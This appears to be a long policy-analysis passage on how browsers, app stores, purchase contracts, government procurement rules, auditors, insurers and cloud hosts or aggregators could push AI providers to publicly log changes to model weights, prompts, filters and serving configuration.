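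Web Application Integrity, Consistency and Transparency (WAICT), a proposal from engineers at Cloudflare, Mozilla and other organisations, addresses this problem. A participating website would list the hashes of all the code in its pages and put the list in a public log. The browser would compare each file with the list and refuse to run any that did not match. Everyone would then get code from the same public record, and researchers could look for malicious versions.

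WAICT would cover only the code that runs in the user's browser: the chat window, the encryption and any checks the page performs. The weights, system prompt, filters and routing stay on the provider's servers, so the provider could change all of them without changing any hash on the list. It could therefore comply fully with WAICT without logging anything about its model.

WAICT would still add a missing check by letting the browser confirm that a chatbot's web page contains the public version of its code. That code could then check the server's attestation against a configuration log and reject an unlogged server. Tinfoil would benefit directly, but websites would choose whether to take part. To bind a frontier provider, browsers would have to require both the WAICT list and the server check from AI sites, and they would first need a way to identify those sites.

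### How much pressure an app store could apply

The compliance formula suggests that an app store's power is large but hard to use. Suppose the imaginary provider, with $20 billion in yearly revenue and logging costs of $5 million, earns 15% of its revenue through one store's apps. Suppose also that removal would cost it only a fifth of that 15% in the first year, because existing users would keep the app and some new ones would use the website. It would lose 3% of its revenue, or $600 million, so it should log if it sees even a 1% chance of removal. After the Grok case, it might reasonably put the chance lower than that, at least for a missing log entry.

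A smaller penalty could work better. If the store held back the app's updates until the check was in place, the provider might lose 0.1% of its revenue, or $20 million. It would then log its configuration changes if it thought the chance of this penalty was above 25%. A chance that high is believable, since reviewers often reject updates and users barely notice. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a store should start with a penalty it is willing to impose.

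The stores' interests are the largest obstacle. Apple and Google take a commission on many subscriptions sold through their apps, so removing a popular chatbot costs them money. They would also be judging their own products and those of their partners. Google makes Gemini, and Apple has built its models with Google's help while offering ChatGPT to its users. In August 2025 xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, claiming that their partnership harmed competition and that the App Store favoured ChatGPT in its rankings. If Apple removed Grok for a logging failure, xAI would have a new argument for its case.

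Competition law also limits the stores. Since 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow other app stores on the iPhone, and Japan has a similar law. A provider refused by one store could therefore move to another, though most users would probably not follow. The Act also requires large stores to offer developers fair and non-discriminatory terms. A logging rule that applied equally to Gemini and Siri could meet that requirement, but Apple would still face suspicion of favoring itself, because its own service already passes a similar check and its rivals' services do not. It would be harder to accuse Apple of this if an independent body wrote the technical standard and ruled on disputed entries.

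## Using purchase contracts

A business that buys an AI service can require in the purchase contract that the provider log its configuration changes. If the provider then fails to log a change, the customer can enforce the contract and withhold payment. But most customers need a frontier model more than its provider needs any one of them, so the wording of the penalty matters as much as the promise to log.

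### A draft clause

In plain words, a logging clause could read as follows.

1. Changes: the provider adds a public log entry for every change to the weights, system prompt, safety filters, routing, tools or numerical precision behind the customer's service.
2. Deadline: the entry appears before the change affects the customer's requests. An urgent security fix may go live first if the entry follows within 24 hours.
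3. Evidence: each answer carries the identifier of its log entry and the log's signed promise. Every month an officer of the provider signs a statement that the service ran under the listed entries and no others.
4. Audit: the customer may test the live service at any time. Once a year an independent auditor compares the provider's deployment records with the log, and customers receive the report.
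5. Remedy: the customer keeps 5% of a month's fee for each missing entry. If the provider does not explain an unlogged change within ten days, the customer's minimum-spending commitment lapses until it does. After deliberate concealment, or a third missing entry in a year, the customer may end the contract and recover prepaid fees.

Limiting the first part to "material" changes would spare both sides hundreds of entries about trivial edits. But the provider would decide what is material, usually before it knows a change's effect. Anthropic saw no regression when it tested the 100-word limit for Claude Code, so it could honestly have left that change out. A contract that lists the components whose changes must be logged leaves less to judgement, and deployment software can make the entries automatically. A customer that doesn't want to read them all can ask for a separate email about the important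 ones.

The clause also has to name the product it covers. A company that calls a model through an API usually writes its own system prompt, so its contract would mainly require the provider to log changes to weights, filters, routing and numerical precision. A business customer has little reason to bargain over the system prompt of the consumer chatbot, which is a separate product. It does have a reason to insist that the log be public, because a provider that informs each customer privately can tell them different things.

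Requiring providers to log a change before they use it is the strictest option and the only one that lets the customer's software check each answer as it arrives. Providers will object that this delays urgent fixes, so the draft allows 24 hours for those. A deadline several days after the change is easier to meet, but a provider could introduce and remove a prompt before anyone outside knew of it. The weakest option counts the deadline from when the provider discovers that a change did harm, so a provider that doesn't look for harm never has to report any.

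The monthly statement alone is the cheapest form of evidence. It takes the provider an hour of a lawyer's time, and if the provider hides a change, a named person has made a false statement. Identifiers and promises need engineering work at the provider, but they allow automatic checks. Customers with very sensitive uses could ask for attestation as well, though few large providers could supply it today.

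Purchase contracts can give audit rights to each customer or to one auditor who reports to all of them. Individual inspections suit a government department with its own experts. A provider with 10,000 business customers could not host 10,000 inspections, so most customers will have to accept a shared report. Every customer can have the right to run tests, though, because tests cost little and don't disturb anyone. The contract should grant this right explicitly, because several providers' standard terms could restrict benchmarking.

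The remedy is the hardest part to get right. A customer that spends $2 million a year would get a credit of about $8,300 for each missing entry, too little to matter to a provider with $20 billion in revenue. At the same rate, contracts worth $2 billion a year would cost the provider $8.3 million per missing entry, more than the $5 million a year that the imaginary provider spends on logging. Credits therefore work only if the clause is in many contracts. Their advantage is that customers will actually claim them.

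Terminating the contract is a bigger threat, but few customers would carry it out over a paperwork failure. Suspending use of the service hurts the customer before it hurts the provider. Suspending the minimum-spending commitment is more promising, because the customer can keep using the service for work that depends on it and move the rest to another provider without paying twice.

### What providers offer business customers now

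Frontier providers' usual terms deal mainly with retiring models. Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that on 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November and recommended a successor. Customers had 61 days to find out whether the successor did their work as well. Those who had built their tests in OpenAI's Evals tool faced a second deadline, because OpenAI planned to close the tool on the same day.

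Several providers also document a way to stay on one fixed version of a model, called pinning. Pinning protects customers from getting new weights under an old name, but it may not freeze the rest of the configuration. Customers can't use the fingerprints that OpenAI returns for its dated models to check whether it does, because the fingerprints vary too much.

A negotiator can fairly present a logging clause as a smaller concession than version pinning. Pinning requires the provider to keep old software running, while a logging clause lets it change anything as long as it records the change.

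### The US budget office's memorandum

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. Its December 2025 memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), sets out what agencies must request when they buy a large language model. The memorandum carries out an executive order against ideological bias in AI. It does not apply to national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

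Agencies must request an acceptable-use policy; a model, system or data card (a summary of how the developer trained and tested the product); user guides; and a way to report biased answers. None of these would reveal the system prompt. An agency may also ask for "enhanced" transparency, which covers system prompts that tell the model how to respond, the types of output that filters block, and any prompts or filters that a reseller has added.

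M-26-04 covers later changes only in a footnote, under which agencies "should similarly consider requiring" new disclosures when a vendor adds features or components to a model under contract. Vendors therefore have to disclose system prompts only if an agency asks, and have to disclose later changes only if it asks again. Hickok (2026) also criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies should amend those contracts where practicable, and no later than when they extend them.

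Two of its provisions would nevertheless suit a logging clause. Vought tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, forcing vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as weights, and a log of hashes would stay within that limit. He also tells them to label the transparency requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can terminate a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The label could also matter in court, because under the False Claims Act a company that knowingly lies about something material to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss. A false monthly statement about the log would then be a serious risk for the officer's company.

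### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other agencies use. After two drafts and two rounds of comments, it released its AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, at the end of September 2026. The clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, a policy that departs from existing regulation before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in its main multi-vendor programme on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

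A contractor must notify the government within seven days of identifying a material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes answers worse or less truthful. The notice describes the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm it found. Because this duty depends on a change's effects, it can cover changes to a system prompt, a filter or a routing rule. But the contractor judges those effects, and it need not report improvements or neutral changes.

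Such a notice might add little. Anthropic withdrew its 100-word limit after four days, so if the clause had applied and the 3% drop had counted as material, a notice sent a week after the discovery would have described a prompt no longer in use. A log would have had an entry on the first day. The notice also goes only to the government, so other customers would have learned nothing from it.

Zava describes three further rights that come closer to a configuration log:

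- Before a contractor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to the successor alongside the old one, for 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- The government may run its own automated tests on the system as its users receive it.
- The contractor must supply, through an API, a summary of the routing decisions, retrieval sources and intermediate steps that the system records.

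The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, as Wiley notes, so a vendor could not stop the tests by citing a ban on benchmarking. Zava recommends that private buyers copy the structure but warns that an evaluation period is useless to a customer with no tests of its own.

The drafts came closer to naming the parts of a configuration. GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), listed advertising and endorsements among the biases that a contractor would have to document on request. The second draft, from June, defined an AI system to include its system prompts, configurations and guardrails. In *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, asked GSA to delete that definition. The same draft exempted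 trade secrets from disclosure, according to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). A vendor could well claim that exemption for its system prompt, but it would have difficulty claiming it for a hash of the prompt.

GSA also asked the public in June whether the draft dealt adequately with foreign-controlled models that somebody could covertly change. So the agency has already considered unannounced changes, though only under foreign control. The formal rulemaking will include a comment period, when anyone who wants a binding log could propose adding one sentence that requires the contractor to record every change in an append-only public log before it reaches government users.

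| | Usual frontier terms | GSA's clause | Draft logging clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | Retirement of a named model | Material changes for the worse; replacement of a model | Every configuration change |
| Timing | 61 days ahead in Anthropic's September case | Seven days after the contractor identifies the change | Before use, with 24 hours for urgent fixes |
| Who learns of it | Customers | The government | Anyone |
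| Testing | Terms may restrict it | The government may test the live system | Customer tests and a yearly audit |
| Main remedy | The customer can leave | Suspension of use; termination | Credit, release from minimum spending, termination |

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors integrate or use models that someone else develops and cannot control what the developer does. BSA likewise complained that contractors can't make duties "flow up" to developers. This objection applies to private contracts as well. GSA partly accepted it. If another company retires the model, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor. Subcontractors that handle government data and run or develop the model must accept the clause too,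 but a developer can avoid it by declining to be a subcontractor.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon went further than asking for notice and treated a vendor's power over its own model as a reason to exclude the vendor. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

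Anthropic had denied in court filings that it could alter or switch off a model the military was already running. An attested log could have settled part of this dispute by showing whether the model had changed since the military approved it, but it could not have addressed the government's fear of what Anthropic might do later. A buyer with that fear needs a veto over updates, or a fixed copy of the model on servers the vendor can't reach.

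Neither side got everything it wanted. Anthropic kept its conditions despite the designation, so even an exceptionally powerful buyer could not dictate terms to a frontier provider by threatening to leave. Logging would be a much smaller concession than the one the Pentagon demanded, so a provider might agree to it sooner. The law also limited the government's power. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. A private company can drop a supplier over almost any disagreement, but a public buyer that penalises missing log entries should apply the rule equally to every vendor and keep it separate from political disputes.

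Vendors also pushed back successfully against GSA. The law firm Burr's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* linked GSA's first draft to the dispute. That draft would have let the government use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. After the industry objected, GSA's June draft limited the licence to the purposes of each contract.

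The government could exclude Anthropic partly because other companies sell comparable models. *GSA, OpenAI Reach OneGov Deal for Discounted ChatGPT Access* (Jamison, 2026) reports that GSA reached a 27-month agreement for discounted access to ChatGPT in the same month as the ruling. A large buyer can evidently do without one frontier provider, but it would be in a much weaker position if all of them refused to log their configuration changes.

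### Why card security rules lasted

Any shop that accepts card payments has to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a set of rules for protecting card data. Visa, Mastercard and three other card networks introduced it in 2004. Most shops have no contract with Visa, so Visa binds the banks that process card payments, and each bank puts the same duty into its contracts with shops. Large shops need a yearly assessment, while small ones mostly fill in a questionnaire.

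Many merchants ignored the standard at first. In December 2006, Visa announced that it would fine banks $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that missed the coming deadlines. It also made its lower transaction fees conditional on compliance. By the end of 2007, more than three-quarters of the largest US merchants had shown that they complied, up from about 12% in early 2006.

The fees may have mattered more than the fines. A fine of $25,000 a month comes to $300,000 a year, but for a retailer with $10 billion in card sales, a fee difference of 0.05% would be worth $5 million. AI buyers could likewise pay slightly more for a logged service. A discount or surcharge is easier to apply than a penalty because the buyer doesn't have to prove a breach each time.

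PCI DSS has been a condition of business for over twenty years, but many companies follow it imperfectly. Verizon's *2020 Payment Security Report* found that only 27.9% of the organisations it assessed stayed fully compliant in 2019. Heartland, a payment processor, had passed its assessment before thieves stole data on more than 100 million cards, in a breach it disclosed in 2009. Visa then removed the company from its list of compliant firms. A yearly assessment of an AI provider's log could also miss a lapse.

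### Why software self-attestation weakened

The US government tried a similar condition for software security. OMB's memorandum M-22-18 (2022) allowed agencies to use a company's software only if the company signed a form confirming that it followed secure development practices. Agencies could also demand a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. OMB later postponed the deadlines, and agencies began collecting forms in 2024.

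The forms proved little, because companies assessed themselves and nobody routinely checked. In January 2025 President Biden ordered a stronger system, with machine-readable evidence and central checks. President Trump cancelled those plans in June. In January 2026 OMB withdrew M-22-18 in memorandum M-26-05, and called the process "unproven and burdensome". Agencies may still request the forms and component lists, but they don't have to.

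The card networks had more leverage, which partly explains the difference. A shop can hardly manage without card payments, and losing one shop barely affects a network, but agencies depended on the software they were supposed to refuse. The networks also had a lasting commercial interest in reducing fraud, and they imposed fines every month. Self-attestation rested on executive policy, so a new administration could end it with a memo.

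Neither M-26-04 nor GSA's clause is permanent. The memorandum expires on its own, and GSA can rescind a deviation before it completes the formal rule. But the terms of a signed contract normally bind the vendor until the contract ends, even if the policy behind them disappears. Agencies that want logging should therefore put it into long contracts early. They should also ask for evidence that software can check, so that the requirement produces more than signed forms.

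### Auditors and insurers behind the buyer

Many business customers already ask cloud companies for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines how a company protects its customers' data and systems. A Type 1 report describes the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period of months. The criteria cover change management, so the auditor checks whether the company approved, tested and recorded its changes. It would be a modest step for the auditor to also check that the provider's deployment records have matching entries in the configuration log.

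Auditors often test only a sample of changes, which can easily miss rare omissions. Suppose a provider made 500 changes in a year and left five out of the log. An auditor who picks 25 changes at random has about a 23% chance of picking any of the five. Software could compare the deployment records for all 500 changes with the log in minutes, so the contract should require a full comparison. The provider keeps those records, so the auditor should also test whether employees can change the service without creating one.

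Certificates specific to AI tend to be less precise. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, shows that a company has a system for managing its AI risks. A company can hold the certificate without telling its customers anything about the prompt it used last week, so a buyer that wants configuration evidence has to ask for it specifically.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a more demanding check, in which outside experts with secure access to private information verify developers' safety and security claims. It defines four AI Assurance Levels, which range from a time-limited audit to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. A buyer could specify one of these levels in a contract instead of writing its own audit procedures. A time-limited audit could confirm that past entries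 in a configuration log match the deployment records. Only an audit near the highest level would reliably expose a provider that keeps false records, and the methods for that are still immature.

Insurers can put pressure on buyers who would not otherwise care about configuration logging. A company that uses an AI model to advise customers may want insurance against wrong advice, and its insurer can ask for proof of which configuration gave the advice. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel a cyber insurance policy, arguing that the customer had falsely claimed to use multi-factor authentication, a second check at login. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer could respond the same way to a false statement about configuration logs.

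This pressure is indirect, because the insurer can refuse the buyer or charge it more but usually has no contract with the model's developer. Some insurers have preferred to exclude losses from generative AI, and standard wording for such exclusions became available in the US in January 2026. An insurer that excludes AI altogether has no reason to ask for a log, but one that wants to sell AI cover does, because dated entries would help it decide whether a loss came from the customer's mistake or from a change at the provider.

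### Whether a buyer can do without a frontier model

A hypothetical bank spends $10 million a year with one frontier provider. Moving all its work elsewhere would cost $6 million in new prompts, repeated tests and poorer results, but the bank values a configuration log at only $0.5 million. The provider knows the bank would not carry out a threat to leave over missing entries.

Now suppose the bank has kept a second provider's model tested and ready for 30% of its tasks, so that moving those tasks would cost only $0.2 million. The bank would gain from carrying out this smaller threat, and the first provider would lose $3 million a year in revenue. That loss is still less than the provider's $5 million logging cost, but the bank's threat is now believable. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a buyer may do better to make part of its work portable before negotiating.

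Portability helps only if another supplier accepts the clause. If no frontier provider will, the buyer can still move simpler tasks to an open model on an attested service like Tinfoil's. For the hardest tasks, it may have to accept weaker terms, such as the monthly statement and the right to test, and ask for the clause again at renewal. The buyer has the most leverage before the first contract, when it has not yet built anything around the model.

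Buyers are in a weaker position than browsers on the other questions. Even a large customer buys only part of what a frontier provider sells, and it can check only the evidence that the provider agrees to supply. A buyer has a real interest in logging where a changed answer could cost it money, as in lending or medicine, but little interest where staff use a chatbot to polish emails. Employees can also bypass the company's contract by using personal accounts.

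A provider could get around the clause by offering a separate logged edition to the customers who demand one, much as vendors already run separate versions of their services for governments. The provider could then keep changing its public chatbot without logging the changes. To prevent this, a large buyer would have to make its purchase conditional on logging for the provider's other products too. It would in effect be paying for a benefit that goes mostly to other people, which a public buyer can justify more easily than a bank can.

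## Using cloud marketplaces and model aggregators

Many customers get AI models through intermediaries rather than from the companies that built them. For example, some use Claude through Amazon's cloud, and others send requests to a service that chooses among twenty hosts of the same DeepSeek model. An intermediary could refuse to offer a model whose configuration is not logged. How well it could check this depends on whether it runs the model, only sells access to it, or forwards requests to somebody else's servers.

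### Who runs the model and who only sells it

Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, hosts the models it offers. A developer such as Anthropic or Cohere delivers its model and the software that runs it, and Amazon installs a copy in accounts the developer can't access. Amazon therefore has the files it serves and knows when it loaded them. Before putting a new delivery into service, it could hash the files and check whether the log contains the hash, without needing to understand the weights.

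A company whose marketplace only lists models and bills for them has much less information. When Microsoft added Claude to its Foundry catalogue in November 2025, the model ran on Anthropic's infrastructure, and Microsoft handled access and payment. The same catalogue offers OpenAI's models, which Microsoft runs itself, so a logging rule for Foundry would require different work from Microsoft depending on the model. Google's catalogue, Vertex AI, offers partners' models alongside Google's own Gemini. Google is both the provider and the cloud for Gemini, so there is no intermediary.

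OpenRouter, an aggregator, handles every request and answer that passes through it, but it can't inspect the servers that produce the answers. It depends on hosts to declare their numerical precision. According to OpenRouter's *For Providers*, a host must supply a machine-readable list of its models, and the standard format includes a field for precision.

Hugging Face is the main public library of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). It stores the files and gives each saved version a hash. It also forwards requests to hosts such as Together AI and Groq, and rents out servers where customers can run a model they choose.

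| | Host | Marketplace that lists and bills | Aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Claude on Bedrock | Claude in Foundry at its launch | OpenRouter |
| What it can see | Files it has loaded, its own filters and settings | Product descriptions, sales | Requests, answers, speed, errors, declared precision |
| What it sets | Serving software, filters, retirement dates; precision of open-weight models | Price display, conditions of sale | Choice of host, retries after a failure |
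| What it could refuse | To load an unlogged version | To list the product or pass on payment | To send requests to an unlogged host |

The host has the best view of configuration changes, but it can't see all of them. If a developer delivers compiled software, Amazon can tell that the files have changed but not what the change does. A cloud provider also can't see the system prompt of a chatbot that the developer runs elsewhere.

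### Why hosts need log entries of their own

A developer's log records what the developer released, but customers use a host's version of it. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring each host's service at a given time, including its own context limit, price, speed and reliability. Of the 29 hosts they observed in late 2025, 23 offered DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models. They work for the company behind AI Ping, which routes requests between hosts, so they benefit if customers believe that the choice of host matters. But other evidence supports their argument.

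Besides using different filters and precision, hosts can retire the same model on different dates, sometimes almost a year apart. Cohere withdrew one version of its Command R model from its own API in September 2025. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon kept serving it until August 2026, without a public notice explaining the difference.

Hosts also make mistakes. After OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Microsoft's service scored unusually low on a benchmark. Willison reported that Microsoft was running an old version of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, which ran every request at medium reasoning effort regardless of the customer's setting. OpenAI had changed nothing, so its log would not have shown the cause. Microsoft has since fixed the fault.

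The same model's accuracy can differ widely between hosts. The research group Epoch AI ran the same science test on GLM-4.6, a Chinese open-weight model, on 15 hosts. According to The Decoder, accuracy was around 80% on Together AI and Fireworks and below 40% on Mancer and AtlasCloud. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies bugs and instability at API providers as the largest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models.

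Two linked entries would cover both companies' decisions. The developer would log each release with the hash of the weights, the template that formats conversations for the model, and the recommended settings. Each host would then log an entry that links to the release and lists the host's own precision, serving software, filters, context limit and retirement date. In the gpt-oss case, Microsoft's entry would have shown an older version of vLLM than its competitors' entries did, which would have given a puzzled customer a possible cause to check.

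Aggregators would need log entries too, because routing is part of the configuration. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the service picks a host at random for each request, giving better-performing hosts a larger share, and tries another if the request fails. Each answer would therefore have to include the identifier of the host's entry, and OpenRouter would have to log changes to its routing rules. An earlier output-testing study found 0.86 changes per endpoint a year. At that rate, 23 hosts of one model would make about 20 changes a year in total, which is a manageable volume.

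### How OpenRouter demotes weak hosts

Aggregators already penalise hosts, but for poor performance rather than missing disclosures. In *Provider Variance*, Clark (2025) announced that OpenRouter would test hosts soon after each new open-weight model's release and share the results with them privately. It would remove any host whose results fell outside an acceptable range and restore it after a fix. Clark did not believe that any host had deliberately lowered quality, and described long-standing partnerships with them.

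OpenRouter automated part of this in March 2026. For requests that let the model use tools, it now ranks hosts by speed, by the share of requests with a malformed tool call, and by two benchmarks, one made up of difficult science questions and one in which the model acts as an airline's customer-service agent. According to its *Auto Exacto*, OpenRouter sets the benchmark cutoff during roughly the first 21 days of testing a model by taking the median score of all the model's hosts and subtracting two standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely scores vary). If the median is 80% and the standard deviation is 3 points, a host whose recent score falls below 74% goes to the back of the queue.

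In early results reported in *Auto Exacto* (Oliva, 2026), the tool-call error rate fell by 88% for GLM-5 and by 36% for gpt-oss-120b (from 5.6% to 3.5%). These are the company's own figures from about two days of traffic. They also reflect requests moving to better hosts, so they don't measure how many hosts improved.

Demotion has several advantages as a penalty. OpenRouter recalculates the rankings about every five minutes, records the thresholds it used, and publishes the scores. A demoted host loses business immediately and can earn it back without negotiating. Customers can avoid the rule by asking for the cheapest host, but most people keep default settings.

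Adapting this system to logging would require a separate signal, because a host's quality doesn't show whether it discloses its changes. Oliva found no measurable effect of lower precision alone on tool calls, and mentions a host using 4-bit numbers that beat hosts using 8-bit ones. A host could therefore reduce its precision without disclosing it and keep its rank. A host that logged every change would still fall in the ranking if its service was slow.

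*Token Arena* (2026), a benchmark of AI services, comes closer to what a configuration log needs. It sends 1,024 fixed prompts to a host and to the developer's own API and compares the probabilities each assigns to possible outputs. A host that scores at least 99.5 out of 100 counts as faithful, one between 95 and 99.5 as drifted, and one below 95 as quantized (run at lower precision) or otherwise modified. The benchmark penalises only undisclosed differences, so a host can run a compressed model without penalty if it labels the product "FP8", for instance. A log entry could also serve as the disclosure. If the developer sells no API, the benchmark compares the host with the best full-precision host available, which is a weaker reference.

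OpenRouter has a milder version of the same idea. Customers can restrict their requests to certain levels of precision, and OpenRouter labels hosts that declare none "unknown". A customer who requires 8-bit precision therefore excludes every host that doesn't state its precision. OpenRouter could add a similar filter for hosts that log their configuration changes.

Declarations can be false, though. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's platform for comparing chatbots, warns that some hosts, notably those reached through OpenRouter, may use lower precision without explicitly disclosing it. On Hacker News, the operator of a smaller gateway called Glama wrote that it had delisted all third-party hosts because some were "obviously lying" about their precision. This is one person's account, but it shows that an intermediary is willing to delist hosts, and that without good evidence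 it may remove honest ones too.

### Moonshot's test for hosts of its models

Developers of open-weight models have their own reason to police hosts, because users blame the model when a host runs it badly. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models and also sells access to the models. After users reported strange benchmark scores, Moonshot found that many of them had used the wrong sampling settings, which control how a model picks its words. It then found widespread differences between its own API and other companies' services.

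Moonshot responded with a public test, the K2 Vendor Verifier. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a tester sends Moonshot's standard set of prompts to a host and compares the replies with stored ones from Moonshot's own API, checking whether the model called a tool and whether the call was valid.

An engineer used the test on a copy of Kimi K2 running on vLLM, sending about 4,000 requests per run. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports the results.

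| Service | Tool calls attempted | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own API | 1,286 | 1,286 | 0 |
| vLLM, first attempt | 248 | 218 | 30 |
| vLLM, after fixes | 1,325 | 1,007 | 318 |

The engineer traced most of the failures to the way vLLM prepared conversations for the model. It left out the marker for the start of Kimi's reply, so the model often continued the user's text. It also turned empty messages into stray code. Separately, vLLM threw away some usable tool calls because their labels had a slightly unexpected format. Moonshot corrected the template files on Hugging Face, and the number of valid calls rose more than fourfold.

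None of these fixes changed the weights, so a log that recorded only a hash of the weights would have shown the same entry before and after them. For open-weight models, an entry therefore has to include the conversation template and the version of the serving software.

The remaining invalid calls revealed that Moonshot's API has a component that stops the model from calling tools the customer has not offered, while vLLM had no equivalent. So even the official service includes a component missing from the published files, and Moonshot would need to log that too.

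Moonshot AI expanded the test when it released Kimi K2.6. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists six checks, including one for images, one for programming, and a long mathematics test meant to expose damage from reduced precision. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each, which is too slow for checking every change but reasonable before a host starts selling a new model. Moonshot gives hosts early access so they can test their systems before release, and promises a public leaderboard.

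The verifier would complement a log but couldn't replace it. It shows that a host differs from Moonshot on the day of the test, but not when the difference arose or whether the host disclosed it. Most of the tests are public, so a dishonest host could recognise the prompts and treat them specially. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it grades, and it grades them against its own API. A neutral body would be a better judge if hosts stood to lose business over the results.

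Developers could go further and choose hosts that log their configuration changes. In July 2026 Together AI (2026) announced a partnership that makes it a launch platform for all of Moonshot's future open-weight models, starting with Kimi K3. Hosts benefit from offering a popular model on its first day, and a developer could limit launch access to hosts that keep a configuration log. It could also put the condition in the model's licence. Kimi K2's licence already requires very large commercial services to display the model's name. A licence condition would not affect models already available on freer terms, and developers might worry that it would lead hosts to choose a competitor's models.

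### The case for clouds as enforcers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for giving cloud providers a role in AI regulation. Training and running the most capable models takes enormous computing power, which only a few companies supply. Governments already use private firms to help enforce rules in other industries. Banks must verify their customers' identities and block illicit payments, and airlines must check passengers and sometimes refuse to let them board.

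The paper by Heim and colleagues proposes four roles for cloud providers: securing models against theft, recording how much computing power each customer uses, verifying what customers are doing, and enforcing the rules by restricting access. For example, a provider could verify that a frontier system has the required licence or certificate before it goes into service. The same check could require a log entry instead. The paper was written about US Executive Order 14110, which the government has since revoked, but its argument does not depend on the order.

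This depends on what a cloud can observe, which makes configuration logging a harder problem than the one Heim and colleagues studied. They mainly considered clouds that rent out servers. Such a cloud can probably tell from billing and basic hardware data whether a customer is training a large model or answering requests, and how much computing power the customer uses. It would need access to the customer's code and data to establish more detailed facts, such as whether the customer ran a particular safety test. A new system prompt barely changes the load on a server, so a cloud that only rents servers to OpenAI couldn't notice one.

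A host like Bedrock can see more because it loads the model itself. Heim and colleagues excluded services that offer ready-made models from their scope, though they thought the same roles could help if governments wanted to regulate such services. Those services are the natural place to start with configuration logging.

In 2026, Ansari widened the set of intermediaries where AI rules might operate to include marketplaces and agent platforms. Some commercial technology already existed for 15 of 20 possible mechanisms for governing models in use. These 15 include controls over which customers can use a model and a switch that suspends a service, so clouds already have the means to refuse service.

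But Ansari also considered how well each mechanism would work against different adversaries, from ordinary users to developers and the companies that deploy models. The off-switch was adequate in only two of 12 combinations of adversary and skill, partly adequate in five and inadequate in two. It didn't apply in the other three. The readiness of the whole set depends on a cooperative deployer, but a configuration log has to work when the deployer would rather hide something, so these ratings are less encouraging than the count of 15 suggests. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, although a second rater who scored the readiness of seven mechanisms agreed exactly on five.

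Google and Amazon already rent out protected servers that can attest to the software they run. If they extended attestation to their ready-made model services, a customer could check a hosted model against the log without relying on the cloud provider's claims.

### What the clouds would lose by refusing

The big cloud providers have invested in the AI companies they would be policing. In October 2025 Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In February 2026 Amazon, which had already invested $8 billion in Anthropic, agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic in early 2025. In November 2025 Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

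A cloud that dropped one of these models would therefore lose sales commission, put its server rentals at risk and reduce the value of its own shares. It would also help its competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude, so if Amazon alone refused an unlogged version, customers could buy it from the other two. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that such ties had drawn the attention of competition authorities in the US and Britain. They wanted any rules to also cover a company's use of its own data centres, so that a firm like Google could not escape them by being its own cloud.

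The threat is weaker still because developers also sell directly to customers. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and they reached it through OpenAI's own website and apps, so no cloud marketplace could have cut them off. A business that loses access to a model on Bedrock can also usually open an account with the developer, although some would hesitate because their security approvals and spending commitments are with Amazon.

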